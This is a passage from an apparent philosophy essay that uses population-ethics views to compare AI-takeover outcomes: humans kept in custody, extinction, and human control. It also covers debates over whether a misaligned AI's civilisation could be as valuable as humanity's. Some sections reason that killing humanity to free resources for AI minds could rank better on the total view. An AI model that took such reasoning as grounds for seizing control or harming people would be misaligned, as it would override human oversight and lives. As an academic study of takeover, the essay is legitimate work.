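Custody still has substantial value on the total view when *s* is small. Its 10^17 good lives are more than 800,000 times the number of people who have ever lived, and their welfare is about two million times that of all past lives. If a takeover were certain and the only question was whether the AI would keep humans or kill them, human control would no longer be one of the options compared. A total utilitarian would then value custody 25 million times as highly as someone who counted only the remaining years of people now alive.

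## Average, variable-value and critical-level views

The total view puts custody close to extinction because it gives every extra life its full value, however many people already exist. Other impersonal views drop that assumption or change how good a life must be to count as a gain. With the same illustrative numbers, some of these views put custody about halfway between extinction and control, and others put it slightly below extinction.

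### Average welfare

The average view values an outcome by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it:

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

Under extinction the average stays at 20, if the shortened lives of the 8 billion people killed also count at 20 each. Custody adds so many lives at 50 (10^17) that the average rises to just under 50. Control raises it to 90.

s = (50 − 20) / (90 − 20) ≈ 0.43

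This is almost eight trillion times the total view's figure. The size of a free civilisation no longer matters, since its average welfare is 90 whether it contains 10^20 people or 10^45. Improving life under custody matters a great deal, and *s* would be 0.86 if welfare there were 80.

Most of the benefit comes early. With about 100 million births a year, it would take roughly 1,300 years for as many people to be born under custody as were born before it, and *s* would then be 0.21. After 100,000 years *s* would be 0.42, and the rest of the billion years would add almost nothing to it.

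Philosophers often discuss the average view but rarely endorse it (Tarsney and Thomas 2024, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*), though the economist John Harsanyi did. One reason it has few supporters is that it makes the value of new lives depend on how good past lives were. If past lives had averaged 60 instead of 20, lives under custody at 50 would lower the average, and *s* would be −1/3. Parfit's example was the ancient Egyptians, whose welfare seems irrelevant to whether anyone should have a child today. It seems just as irrelevant to whether it would be better for an AI to spare humanity.

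A defender can reply that the average should include only people who live from now on. Under extinction, that leaves only the 8 billion victims. If their shortened lives averaged 40, *s* would be 0.2, so a figure that hardly mattered before would now determine the result.

Tarsney and Thomas add that two people who follow this rule can defeat their own aims. Suppose Anna must create either one person at welfare 0, who will be dead when Ben makes his choice, or one person at −1, who will live later. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Anna creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that person and creates the one at 6, which gives Anna an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben creates the three people at 5 because they offset the −1 more than one person at 6 would, and the average is 3.5. Anna therefore creates the person at −1, although a person at 0 followed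 by three at 5 would have been better by both her standard and Ben's.

### Where extra lives stop mattering

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, started from the common thought that extra people add more value to a small population than to a large one. On his variable-value views, average welfare is multiplied by a function of population size that rises and then levels off. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, credit the economist Yew-Kwang Ng with a fully specified version in 1986. One such formula is

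V = average welfare × (1 − exp(−n/K))

where *n* is the number of people who ever live. While *n* is far below *K*, the bracket is close to n/K, so V is proportional to total welfare. Once *n* is far above *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and V is simply the average.

| *K* | *s* for custody |
|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.43 |
| 10^12 | 0.54 |
| 10^17 | 0.35 |
| 10^20 | 0.0006 |
| 10^30 | 9 × 10^-14 |

At a *K* of 10^12, custody does better than on the average view. The 128 billion people who have lived so far are few enough on this scale that extinction scores only 2.4, while custody scores 50 and control 90. At a *K* of 10^20, even 10^17 people are a small population, and custody falls far behind control. The verdict therefore depends almost entirely on the population size at which added lives stop mattering, which the formula does not specify.

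Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, calibrate *K* against a judgement that most people share. Adding one happy professor in a rich country today, with no effect on anyone else, should not make the world worse, even if the future is vast and most people in it live far better than the professor. For one such future, they calculate that *K* must be at least 2.35 × 10^12. The view is then close to the total view for populations of ordinary size. It takes 1.3 trillion people to outweigh 10 billion who are each a hundred times better off, compared with 1 trillion on the total view.

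With that *K*, custody would still have an *s* of 0.55. But the required *K* grows with the size of the future. If adding one life at welfare 50 to the illustrative control, with its 10^30 lives at 90, must not make it worse, *K* has to be at least 7 × 10^29. *s* then falls to about 10^-13, only twice the total view's figure. Anyone who wants a *K* of 10^12 and accepts that control could be so large must accept that adding this good life would make it worse. Spears and Stefánsson mention that one could also avoid this by capping how much any one person's welfare can contribute. A cap close to 50 would raise custody's ratio, since the better lives under control would then count for little more than lives under custody.

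### A level that lives must exceed

Suppose an AI filled space with 10^32 humans whose lives were barely worth living, at welfare 1. The total view ranks this above control, because 10^32 is more than 9 × 10^31. This is the repugnant conclusion with an AI in charge. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson introduced critical-level views in 1984, and these avoid it by subtracting a constant *c* from every life:

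V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

When *c* is 0, this is the total view. When *c* is 60, each barely tolerable life counts as −59, so adding 10^32 of them would be a disaster. Each life under the illustrative custody also falls 10 short of the critical level, so custody adds a total value of −10^18. Control adds 10^30 lives that each exceed the level by 30, for a total value of 3 × 10^31.

s = −10^18 / (3 × 10^31) ≈ −3 × 10^-14

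Custody is worse than extinction, but a chance of control of one in thirty trillion would make up for the difference.

Sparing the people now alive still counts in custody's favour. They already exist, so the 60 is subtracted whether or not the AI kills them, and each gains 25 by living out the rest of their life. The total gain is 2 × 10^11, and 20 billion later births at −10 each would cancel it. At 100 million births a year, custody is better than extinction only if births stop within about 200 years.

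The ranking depends on the choice of *c*. If *c* is below 50, custody ranks above extinction, and if it is above 90, even control ranks below extinction. Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, objects that the threshold is too sharp. In a series of lives, each with one more hangnail's worth of pain than the last, the view implies that there are two consecutive lives such that any number of the first is better than any number of the second. With *c* at 50, a billion years of custody at 50.1 would be better than extinction, and a billion years at 49.9 would be worse.

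A high critical level also leads to what Gustaf Arrhenius called the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with miserable lives can be better than adding people with good ones. With *c* at 60, an AI that tormented 10^15 people at welfare −100 would add −1.6 × 10^17, while giving 10^17 people good lives at 50 would add −10^18, which is worse. The average view has the same problem when custody is only modestly good. Custody at welfare 10 would lower the all-time average from 20 to 10, while an AI that tormented a billion people at −100 and then let humanity end would lower it only to 19.

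Greaves describes the resulting dilemma, in which lowering *c* makes the sadistic cases milder but lets a huge population with lives just above the new level rank above a smaller one with excellent lives. Bossert and colleagues prove that any view in a broad family, which includes both variable-value and critical-level views, implies the sadistic conclusion if it avoids the repugnant one. The proof needs one further condition, roughly that a few unusual lives make little difference in a very large, otherwise equal population. Theodore Sider constructed a formula that avoids both conclusions by giving the most weight to the happiest people, but it counts transferring welfare from the badly off to the well off as an improvement, and Sider did not defend it. Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, which would bring back the total view and its tiny positive *s*.

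### Critical ranges

A critical-range view uses many critical levels instead of one. One outcome is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every level in the range. If each outcome scores higher than the other at some level, the two are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. John Broome defends a view of this kind, but he holds that in such cases it is indeterminate which outcome is better.

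With critical levels ranging from 0 to 60, custody is better than extinction at every level up to 50 and worse at levels just above 50, so the two are incommensurable. Control is better than both at every level. Raising welfare under custody from 50 to 51 would improve custody but still not make it better than extinction, whereas any such improvement would have done so if the two had been equally good. *s* has a spread of values, from −3 × 10^-14 to 5.6 × 10^-14, instead of a single value. This spread matters when custody and extinction are the only options, but it hardly affects a choice that also changes the chance of control.

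Incommensurability can prevent the view from counting an outcome as worse even when it involves large losses. One AI might spare all 8 billion people but allow no births, while another kills them all and raises 10^17 new people at welfare 50. The second outcome scores higher at a level of 0 and lower at a level of 60, so the view does not count it as worse, despite the 8 billion killings. Thornley and Broome both find this "greedy" neutrality troubling, while others, including Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz, accept it. Their acceptance is easier to understand in small cases, such as a couple's decision to have a child at a slight loss of welfare to themselves, than in this one.

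### When one life ends and another begins

Critical-level views are supposed to have an advantage over the average view because they don't require research into ancient Egypt. Thornley argues in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* that they sometimes do require it. Suppose a scientist could build a duplicate of Tutankhamun. Because these views subtract a constant for each life, the value of building the duplicate would depend on whether it continued the old life or began a new one. Whether it continued the old life might depend on how closely it resembled the pharaoh.

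Custody could make this problem practical. Suppose an AI scans 8 billion people, destroys their bodies and runs them as software, giving each a further 50 units of welfare. If the critical level *c* is 60, this adds 4 × 10^11 units of value if their lives continue, but subtracts 8 × 10^10 if the software versions are new people. Whether the event is a large benefit or a loss therefore depends on a question about personal identity.

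A defender can say that a life cannot resume once it has stopped, just as a fire that has gone out cannot be relit as the same fire. The software versions would then be new people, and nobody would need to compare their memories with the originals'. But an AI that briefly paused its software people would then end their lives at each pause. If it paused them often enough, the view would count each wonderful life as a series of very short ones, each with 60 subtracted. Thornley shows that, on this view, enough of these interrupted lives would be worse than any population of awful lives.

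### A thousand people in a space station

An AI that killed almost everyone now alive, then kept only a thousand people at a time for the same billion years and at the same welfare of 50, would keep 12.5 billion people in total.

| View | *s*, 8 billion people at a time | *s*, a thousand at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.6 × 10^-14 | 7 × 10^-21 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Variable-value, *K* = 10^12 | 0.54 | 0.006 |
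| Variable-value, *K* = 10^20 | 0.0006 | 7 × 10^-11 |
| Critical level of 60 | −3 × 10^-14 | −4 × 10^-21 |
| Critical range from 0 to 60 | incommensurable with extinction | incommensurable with extinction |

The average view is the most favorable to the station. The station's inhabitants would eventually make up about 9% of everyone who had ever lived, raising average welfare from 20 to 22.7. On the critical-level view, the station is better than full custody because it contains fewer lives below the critical level.

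The average view and the variable-value view can also rank kinds of custody differently. If the AI kept a thousand people at a time on the station in luxury, at welfare 90, *s* would be 0.09 on the average view. If it instead kept 8 billion people at a time at welfare 20, no better off than people in the past, *s* would be about 0, because the average would not change. On the variable-value view with a *K* of 10^12, the order reverses, with an *s* of about 0.01 for the station and 0.2 for the larger population.

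### Animals and distant minds

The averages so far include only humans. An average over all welfare subjects, beings whose lives can go well or badly for them, would also include past animals and any minds beyond Earth. These belong to what Tarsney and Thomas call the background population, the lives that exist at the same welfare levels whichever option someone chooses. Tarsney and Thomas show that a large enough background population changes how the average view behaves.

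Suppose the background contains *z* lives with average welfare *c*. An option adds *n* more lives with total welfare *T*. The average then changes by

(T + cz) / (z + n) − c = (T − cn) / (z + n)

The numerator on the right, *T* − *cn*, is the score that a critical-level view with level *c* would give the added lives. The denominator is the total number of lives, which is nearly the same for every option when *z* is always much larger than *n*. Dividing every score by the same number changes neither their order nor their ratios, so the average view agrees with a critical-level view whose level is the background's average welfare. Variable-value views also agree with it, because their function of population size is almost flat in a population that large, so changes in the average determine the comparison.

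The figure of 0.43 came from a small background population of 128 billion people at welfare 20. The critical-level scores were 3 × 10^18 for custody and 7 × 10^31 for control, but dividing them by about 10^17 lives for custody and 10^30 for control removed control's advantage in numbers. A background population far above 10^30 would restore that advantage.

Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. They assume that 10^11 wild mammals were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year. The same method gives at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates over the past 500 million years. Most were small and died young, so their average welfare was probably close to zero.

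Some readers suggested that a mouse should count for less than a human. A weight of one fiftieth would leave a background population of about 10^16, and weighting by lifespan and number of cortical neurons would leave about 10^13. The table applies these estimates and two imagined backgrounds of distant minds to the average view.

| Background | Average welfare | *s* for custody |
|---|---|---|
| Past humans only | 20 | 0.43 |
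| 10^13, mammals weighted by neurons and lifespan | 0 | 0.55 |
| 10^16, mammals weighted at one fiftieth | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6.6 × 10^17 mammals | 0 | 0.07 |
| 5 × 10^20 vertebrates | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 10^32 distant minds | 0 | 5.6 × 10^-14 |
| 10^32 distant minds | 70 | −10^-13 |

A modest number of animals raises *s*, because they lower the average under extinction to almost zero while the 10^17 people under custody still outnumber them. Once the animals outnumber those people, custody can no longer raise the average much, and *s* falls. A variable-value view with a *K* of 10^12 gives the same figures as the average view in every row that includes animals or distant minds. Minds that the AI ran for itself would also count toward the average, but they would not be background because their existence would depend on the outcome.

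The last two rows are far more speculative. The whole universe appears to be at least a hundred times as large as the part anyone from Earth could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, at least 99% of them are out of reach and belong to the background. A hundred civilisations as populous as the illustrative control would contain 10^32 minds. If their welfare averaged 0, the average and total views would give the same verdict on custody. If it averaged 70, custody would be worse than extinction on the average view. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about such civilisations than about the past animals, and say that the welfare of advanced aliens could be anywhere from very low to very high.

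They also work out how a large background population changes the value of preventing a catastrophe. In their example, 10^10 people are alive at welfare 1, and survival would bring 10^17 more at welfare 2. They ask how much welfare per person the present generation should give up to cut the risk of losing that future by one in a hundred million. On the average view, the answer is 0.00000002 with no background population, 0.00004 with a background of 10^13 lives at welfare 0, and 0.2 with 10^20. So someone who holds the average view and counts all past vertebrates should be willing to have the present generation give up a fifth of its welfare for this very small reduction in risk. That holds even though the future in the example has no more people than the illustrative custody.

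If wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, the background average is negative, and adding people whose lives are bad can raise it. If a large background population averages −10, custody with lives at −5 would be better than extinction. Parfit argued against the average view with a similar case, in which tyrants make most people suffer and truthfully promise to make any new children suffer slightly less. Mogensen reports that he and some colleagues tested non-philosophers' intuitions about this. Participants tended to think it good to add unhappy people if this raised the average when they compared specific populations, but they leaned the other way when asked in the abstract, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good).

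Future animals also create a problem for a positive critical level. If custody preserves wild nature and extinction destroys it, a billion years of custody would include about 10^19 mammals with welfare near 0. At a critical level of 60, they would add −6 × 10^20 to the total, six hundred times the humans' shortfall. Blackorby and his co-authors suggest a lower level for species whose members have less sense of their own past and future. Mogensen replies that this brings back the repugnant conclusion, since enough ants with lives barely worth living would then be better than any number of flourishing humans.

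## Counting the AI's own minds

The figures so far include no new welfare after extinction, apart from that of animals and distant minds that exist either way. But an AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation, and impersonal views count the welfare of any mind that has it. If the AI's minds have lives that go well or badly for them, those lives count under both custody and extinction, and these minds could vastly outnumber the humans in custody.

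### The value of extinction when AI minds count

Let *A* be the total welfare of the AI civilisation if it uses all the resources it can reach, *h* the welfare of the humans it keeps, and *C* the value of control. Let *k* now be the fraction of its resources that the AI spends on keeping humans. Past human lives cancel out, as before. Extinction is then worth *A*. Under custody, the AI's minds lose the fraction *k* of their resources and the humans add *h*, so custody is worth *A* − *kA* + *h*.

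s = (A − kA + h − A) / (C − A) = (h − kA) / (C − A)

If *A* is below *C*, *s* is positive only when *h* is greater than *kA*, which means custody is better than extinction only if humans get more welfare from their share of the resources than AI minds would have got from it. The formula assumes that the AI civilisation's welfare is proportional to its resources, and that the AI builds the same kind of civilisation whether or not it spares humanity.

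With the illustrative numbers, *h* is 5 × 10^18 and *C* is 9 × 10^31. Custody then falls below extinction once *A* exceeds about 0.006% of *C* if *k* is a billionth, the high end of the earlier estimates, or about 5.6% of *C* if *k* is a trillionth, the low end.

| Value of *A* | *s* if *k* is a trillionth | *s* if *k* is a billionth | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 × 10^-14 | 5.6 × 10^-14 | control, custody, extinction |
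| 1% of *C* | 4.6 × 10^-14 | −10^-11 | control, then custody or extinction depending on *k* |
| 25% of *C* | −2.6 × 10^-13 | −3.3 × 10^-10 | control, extinction, custody |
| Equal to *C* | undefined | undefined | control and extinction tied, then custody |
| Twice *C* | 1.9 × 10^-12 | 2 × 10^-9 | extinction, custody, control |
| As bad as *C* is good | 5.3 × 10^-13 | 5 × 10^-10 | control, custody, extinction |

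If the AI's machines have no welfare of any kind, *A* is zero and the result on the total view is the same as before. If *A* is a quarter of *C* and *k* is a trillionth, AI minds would get 2.25 × 10^19 in welfare from the resources that humans use, while the humans get 5 × 10^18. On the total view, the outcome is then slightly better if the AI kills 8 billion people and gives their share to its own minds. Someone who uses the total view only to rank outcomes can still say that the killing is wrong, but a classical utilitarian can't, because classical utilitarians judge acts by their outcomes.

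The ratio becomes misleading as *A* approaches *C*. If *A* fell short of *C* by one part in a trillion and *k* was also a trillionth, *s* would be −0.94, but only because the gap between *A* and *C* would be so small. Once *A* exceeds *C*, takeover is no longer a loss on the total view. A small positive *s* then ranks control last and custody just below extinction, as it does on Benatar's view.

A negative *A* favours custody, mostly because humans would use resources on which the AI would otherwise run suffering minds. If the AI civilisation is as bad as control is good and *k* is a billionth, custody is better than extinction by 9 × 10^22. Human welfare accounts for about one part in 18,000 of that, and the rest comes from preventing the AI minds' suffering. Even miserable humans would improve the total if they suffered less than the minds they displaced. An asteroid that killed everyone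 before anyone built the AI would be far better than either custody or extinction by takeover.

The illustrative *C* counts only biological humans, but people who kept control might also create artificial minds. If they filled space with simulated people, as in Bostrom's larger estimate, *C* would be about 9 × 10^46. Biological humans would then be a very inefficient source of welfare. Even with *k* at a trillionth, custody would be better than extinction only if *A* was below about 6 × 10^-17 of *C*. An AI could avoid this inefficiency by running its humans as software. If these simulated humans needed no more computing power than its other minds, custody at welfare 50 would be better than extinction as long as the minds they displaced would have had an average welfare below 50.

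### Estimates of digital minds and their welfare

MacAskill describes a prevailing approach to improving the future that treats both human extinction and misaligned takeover as having roughly zero value, which amounts to setting *A* near zero. In 2018, Christiano guessed that the AI's own flourishing would recover about 25% of the value lost by building a misaligned AI, but he said more thought could move that figure down to 0% or above 90%. He also warned against confusing an AI whose experiences matter with an AI that wants good things. An AI could deserve kind treatment and still fill the universe with something worthless, and he thought its goals mattered more in the long run.

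Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, finds that there could be hundreds of millions of artificial minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. He counts systems by observable traits: stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. In some of his analyses, a system gets 1 to 3 points for each trait, and its degree of mindedness depends on the square of the total, so a system with 10 points counts about twice as much as one with 7. This method doesn't establish whether a system has welfare. Shiller thinks that today's systems matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some way that isn't obvious.

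It is also hard to say where one digital mind ends and another begins. In Shiller's example, one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred virtual friends. The total view counts only their combined welfare, but on a critical-level view the number of lives also matters, because the critical level is subtracted once for each life. If the friends had a combined welfare of 5,000 and the critical level was 60, they would add 4,940 to the value of the outcome if counted as one mind, but reduce it by 1,000 if counted as a hundred.

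Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 73% chance that such systems will ever exist. Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first one is a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median forecast was that digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. Respondents' mean rating of digital minds' net welfare ten years after the first one was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), where 4 was roughly neutral. One in five expected net welfare to be negative. The sample probably overrepresents people who already took digital minds seriously.

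These forecasts cover a few years or decades, mostly in a world that humans still run, so they are weak evidence about a civilisation that an AI would build across many star systems. Some of the respondents' reasons for pessimism, such as users mistaking conscious systems for tools, might disappear if humans lost power. Others could persist, since an AI might still train its workers in ways that made them suffer, or give them endless monotonous tasks. Respondents also mentioned that digital minds might enjoy succeeding at their work and might be able to alter themselves to avoid bad experiences, but a worker built by a more powerful AI could alter itself only if that AI allowed it.

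### Barnett's argument against a preference for humans

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) argues that total utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer a future under human control. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but an AI that did so would probably replace human civilisation with its own. Bostrom's argument about lost future lives therefore applies to AI only if the AI's civilisation would be worth much less than humanity's. Barnett thinks its value is very uncertain, but could plausibly be about the same and might even be greater.

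One of Barnett's reasons is that consciousness may not be rare. Humans and octopuses both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. Leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and an AI could process information too. An AI with strange goals could also take satisfaction in achieving them. Barnett sees no great moral difference between a person's desire for a luxury watch and an AI's desire for another paperclip, if both feel satisfied when they get what they want. Under preference utilitarianism, which counts the satisfaction of desires, the AI's desires might matter even if it isn't conscious.

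His other main reason is that humans aren't very utilitarian. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings. Most want to preserve wild nature even though wild animals suffer, and many now choose to have few or no children. A misaligned AI that learned from human writing would probably pick up human moral concepts, and it might lack some of the human preferences that get in the way of creating more welfare. For example, it could put computers running conscious minds on land that people would have kept as wilderness.

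Barnett concludes that anyone who wants to delay AI to keep humans from being replaced needs some other reason. He suspects that many people care about the human species itself as well as the people in it, a view he calls "human species preservationism". Someone who held this view might accept a 100-year delay in curing ageing, with billions of early deaths as a result, to cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Barnett rejects the view as discrimination by species. He also argues separately for developing AI quickly, based on what people now alive would gain from advanced AI.

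This diagnosis doesn't explain why Bostrom and many others who worry about AI count custody as a catastrophe. Custody preserves the human species, so someone who cared only about the species should consider it nearly as good as control. Bostrom and the others must also care about something else, such as who decides what the rest of the universe will contain.

### What the AI would aim at

Barnett's critics mostly accept that AI minds could matter, but they doubt that a misaligned AI would produce nearly as much value as humans would. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that most value will come from beings who deliberately try to create good lives, because computers devoted to that purpose could produce far more welfare than computers doing economic work.

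Suppose they could produce a million times as much. If free humans set aside 1% of their resources for this purpose and the AI set aside nothing, control would be worth about ten thousand times as much as the AI civilisation. Even then, custody would rank slightly below extinction if keeping humans took a billionth of the AI's resources. Greenblatt's argument is a much better reason to prevent a takeover than to prefer one in which humans survive.

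Greenblatt expects thoughtful humans to agree with one another more, after reflection, than they would agree with an AI whose values came from a flawed training process. He doesn't think selfishness undermines this argument, because it reduces the value of both futures. Barnett replies that a happy selfish mind counts as much as a happy mind created out of kindness. He also suggests that a small, very rich human population could produce less welfare than a large population of AIs that each consumed little. Greenblatt answers that selfish beings would have little interest in creating others, so there would be far fewer minds than if someone set out to create as many good lives as possible.

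Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offers a simple model in the same discussion. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, humans hold a thousand of them, and one of that thousand is yours. An AI aligned with humanity gives your values a weight of 1/1,000. An AI whose values are drawn at random from the full million gives them an expected weight of 1/1,000,000. If only your values produce anything worthwhile, *A* is a thousandth of *C*. Barnett points out that the next generation of humans may not share your values either, and that utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago. Shah agrees that this is somewhat worrying but expects to have much more in common with future humans than with a misaligned AI.

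The model depends on valuable goals being rare. Barnett thinks wanting many good experiences is a simple goal that many kinds of mind could develop. Shah thinks people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, all of which an AI might lack. Pain helps animals learn, but AI training usually uses a separate process to adjust the system after it has acted. The system never receives the penalty as an input, so it may have nothing to feel.

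*Against Coercion* (2026) describes another way *A* could be high. If moral truths exist independently of human opinion, as mathematical truths seem to, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would discover and adopt them whatever its designers wanted. It would then disagree with humans only where they were wrong. The argument also requires the AI to care about moral truths, because it might know what is right and not care. If it did care, the truth about killing would matter to it as much as the truth about welfare. An AI that discovered a duty not to kill would spare people even if doing so slightly lowered total welfare.

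Doubts about human values affect *C* instead. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that it is far from obvious that human preferences are the right target for AI, since some people are sociopaths or sadists. A free humanity might fill part of the universe with suffering, or achieve only 5–10% of the best feasible value, as MacAskill expects. He allows that AI systems running society could achieve a near-best future if they found the right moral view and acted on it. If control reached only 5% of the best feasible value, an AI civilisation that reached 6% would be better on the total view.

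### The burden of proof

Barnett and his critics disagree about what to assume when there is so little evidence. Barnett thinks that people who expect aligned AIs to create more welfare should have to give evidence for this, especially if they want to delay a technology on that basis. Without such evidence, he considers the value of alignment roughly neutral for a total utilitarian. But the claim that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one also needs support, and calling the opposite view speciesist does not support it.

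Shah denies that ignorance is symmetrical. We know that some humans care about creating good lives, whereas a misaligned AI would differ from humans in unknown ways and so would probably lack some of the traits that make people care. Barnett answers that it might also lack human attitudes that hinder utilitarian aims. Shah replies that losing those attitudes helps only if the AI keeps the utilitarian ones, but he agrees that alignment work could be harmful from a total utilitarian perspective. The disagreement depends partly on how far a "misaligned" AI would be from human values. Shah says he might accept much of Barnett's position if developers had nearly succeeded in aligning the AI.

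One commenter argues that humans should keep control while they are unsure, because they could still hand the universe to AIs later. Christiano gave the same reason in 2018 for preferring an aligned AI even to a misaligned one that would probably do well. Greenblatt points out that the option to hand over later is valuable only if the people in charge would eventually choose well. Barnett objects that the argument already assumes that human values are the right ones to preserve.

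General scepticism about the far future doesn't avoid the problem. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), part of MacAskill's series, considers someone who thinks any civilisation is better than none but that nobody can predict which civilisations will be better than others. This person has no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover, since the AI would probably build a civilisation too. Anyone who judges the AI's civilisation worse should also be willing to judge whether a century of American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

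Forethought applies similar reasoning to ordinary extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, there would be a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, aliens would have about an even chance of settling this part of the universe. If those civilisations would be as good as humanity's on average, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears. An expanding AI could prevent both kinds of replacement, so a takeover by a worthless AI could be worse than an asteroid. This doesn't favour custody over extinction by AI, because the AI could prevent these replacements whether or not it spared humans.

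For a total utilitarian who maximises expected value, neither side bears the burden of proof. Whether custody is better than extinction depends on the expected value of *A*. Suppose there is a 6% chance that the AI civilisation would be as good as control and a 94% chance that it would be worth nothing. If *k* is a trillionth, custody is then slightly worse than extinction. If *k* is a billionth, a one in 17,000 chance of a civilisation as good as control is enough to make custody worse. An equal chance of a civilisation as bad as control is good would cancel this out and make custody better again.

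All of these comparisons assume that the AI's other plans stay the same. But an AI that spared humans might have done so because it cared about other minds, and it might treat its own minds better too. If this raised the value of its civilisation by one millionth of *C*, the gain would be 9 × 10^25, or 18 million times the welfare of all the humans in custody. On the total view, developers who consider training an AI to spare humans should therefore ask mainly how the training would change its treatment of every other mind. A narrow rule against killing humans might not change that treatment at all. A broader concern for conscious beings might, and the change could matter far more than the human lives saved.

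## The lives of people now alive

The fate of the 8 billion people alive at the takeover hardly affects the comparison on the total view, but it is nearly all that matters on presentism and necessitarianism. These person-affecting views give no weight to the 10^17 people who might live under custody, the 10^30 who might live under human control, or any minds that the AI would build afterwards. Custody keeps the living alive, so these views seem to rank it far above extinction, though this depends on how long and how well the same people would have lived if humans had kept control.

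### Which people count

Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, adds a second condition to the idea that a better outcome must be better for someone: an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Few people object to either condition when the same individuals exist in both outcomes, but disputes arise when someone exists in only one of them.

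*How important is population ethics* (Uehiro Centre, 2014) defines a merely possible person as someone whose existence depends on what people do now. Presentism leaves such people out because they are not alive when the choice is made, and necessitarianism leaves them out because they would exist under only some of the options.

Presentism and necessitarianism disagree about people who are not yet born but will be, whatever anyone chooses. Suppose developers decide in 2026 whether to train an AI to spare humans if it ever takes over, and it takes over in 2050, when a girl born in 2040 is ten. If the training had no effect on who her parents were or when they conceived her, she exists whichever option the developers choose, so necessitarianism counts her death, but presentism doesn't because she was not alive in 2026.

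In a steady population of 8 billion where everyone lives to 80, such children would number 2.4 billion in 2050, all under 24. They would have 68 years left on average, or about 163 billion years in total, while the 5.6 billion older people would have about 157 billion. A presentist judging the training in 2026 would therefore ignore just over half of the years of life that extinction would destroy. If the choice came on the day of the takeover, both views would count the same 8 billion people.

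When a decision affects daily life across the world, few unborn people are certain to exist whichever option is chosen. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer gives the example of a carbon policy that changes when and how people conceive, so that the trillions alive two centuries later are different people from those who would otherwise have lived. A worldwide pause in AI development could have the same effect within a generation. Necessitarianism would then count hardly anyone whom presentism leaves out. But a little-noticed change to one company's training methods might leave most conceptions unchanged for some years.

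*Repugnance and replacement* notes that many theories, including many person-affecting ones, would in principle endorse killing humans against their will to make room for far happier beings. The total view allows this kind of replacement, but presentism and narrow forms of necessitarianism do not, because they give no weight to the replacements' happiness. On these two views, raising a new population from stored embryos would do nothing to make up for the killing.

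### What the living stand to lose

If 8 billion people have 40 years left each, they would lose 320 billion years of life in extinction and none under custody with ordinary lifespans. If control would also have given them 40 years each, and only the number of years matters, *s* is 1. Including the quality of those years, at the illustrative welfare levels, lowers *s* to 50/90, or 0.56.

But people who kept control of a superintelligence might live far longer than 80 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that it would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live roughly 1,400 more years on average. Bostrom considers this conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or keep backup copies of people's minds.

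Compared with control, extinction would then deprive the living of 11.2 trillion years of life. Custody with ordinary lifespans would deprive them of almost as many, 10.9 trillion, because 40 years is very little compared with 1,400. The value of *s* is 40/1,400, or about 0.03. Someone who accepted this figure would give up certain custody for a 3% chance of control, even with a 97% chance that everyone died.

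Most people would refuse that gamble with their own lives. Bostrom remarks that few would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He models this reluctance by raising the amount of life to a power below 1, so that each extra year adds less than the last. Estimates of the power from health economics range from about 0.65 to 0.85, and he uses 0.74 as a middle value. Custody's share is then (40/1,400)^0.74, or about 0.07, so a risk-averse person still places custody much closer to extinction than to control.

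Discounting later years has a much larger effect. Bostrom tries a pure time preference of 3% a year, at which a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. If people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 each year under custody and 1 in 1,400 under control, their remaining lives are worth

1 / (1/40 + 0.03) ≈ 18.2 years under custody

1 / (1/1,400 + 0.03) ≈ 32.6 years under control

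and *s* is about 0.56. It would be about 0.7 if everyone in custody died exactly 40 years later instead of at a constant rate.

The table compares custody with 40 years of ordinary life under several assumptions about control. Life is equally good in both cases in every row except the last.

| Average life left under control | How the years count | *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | equally | 1 |
| 60 years | equally | 0.67 |
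| 1,400 years | equally | 0.03 |
| 1,400 years | each further year adds less (power of 0.74) | 0.07 |
| 1,400 years | discounted at 1.5% a year | 0.39 |
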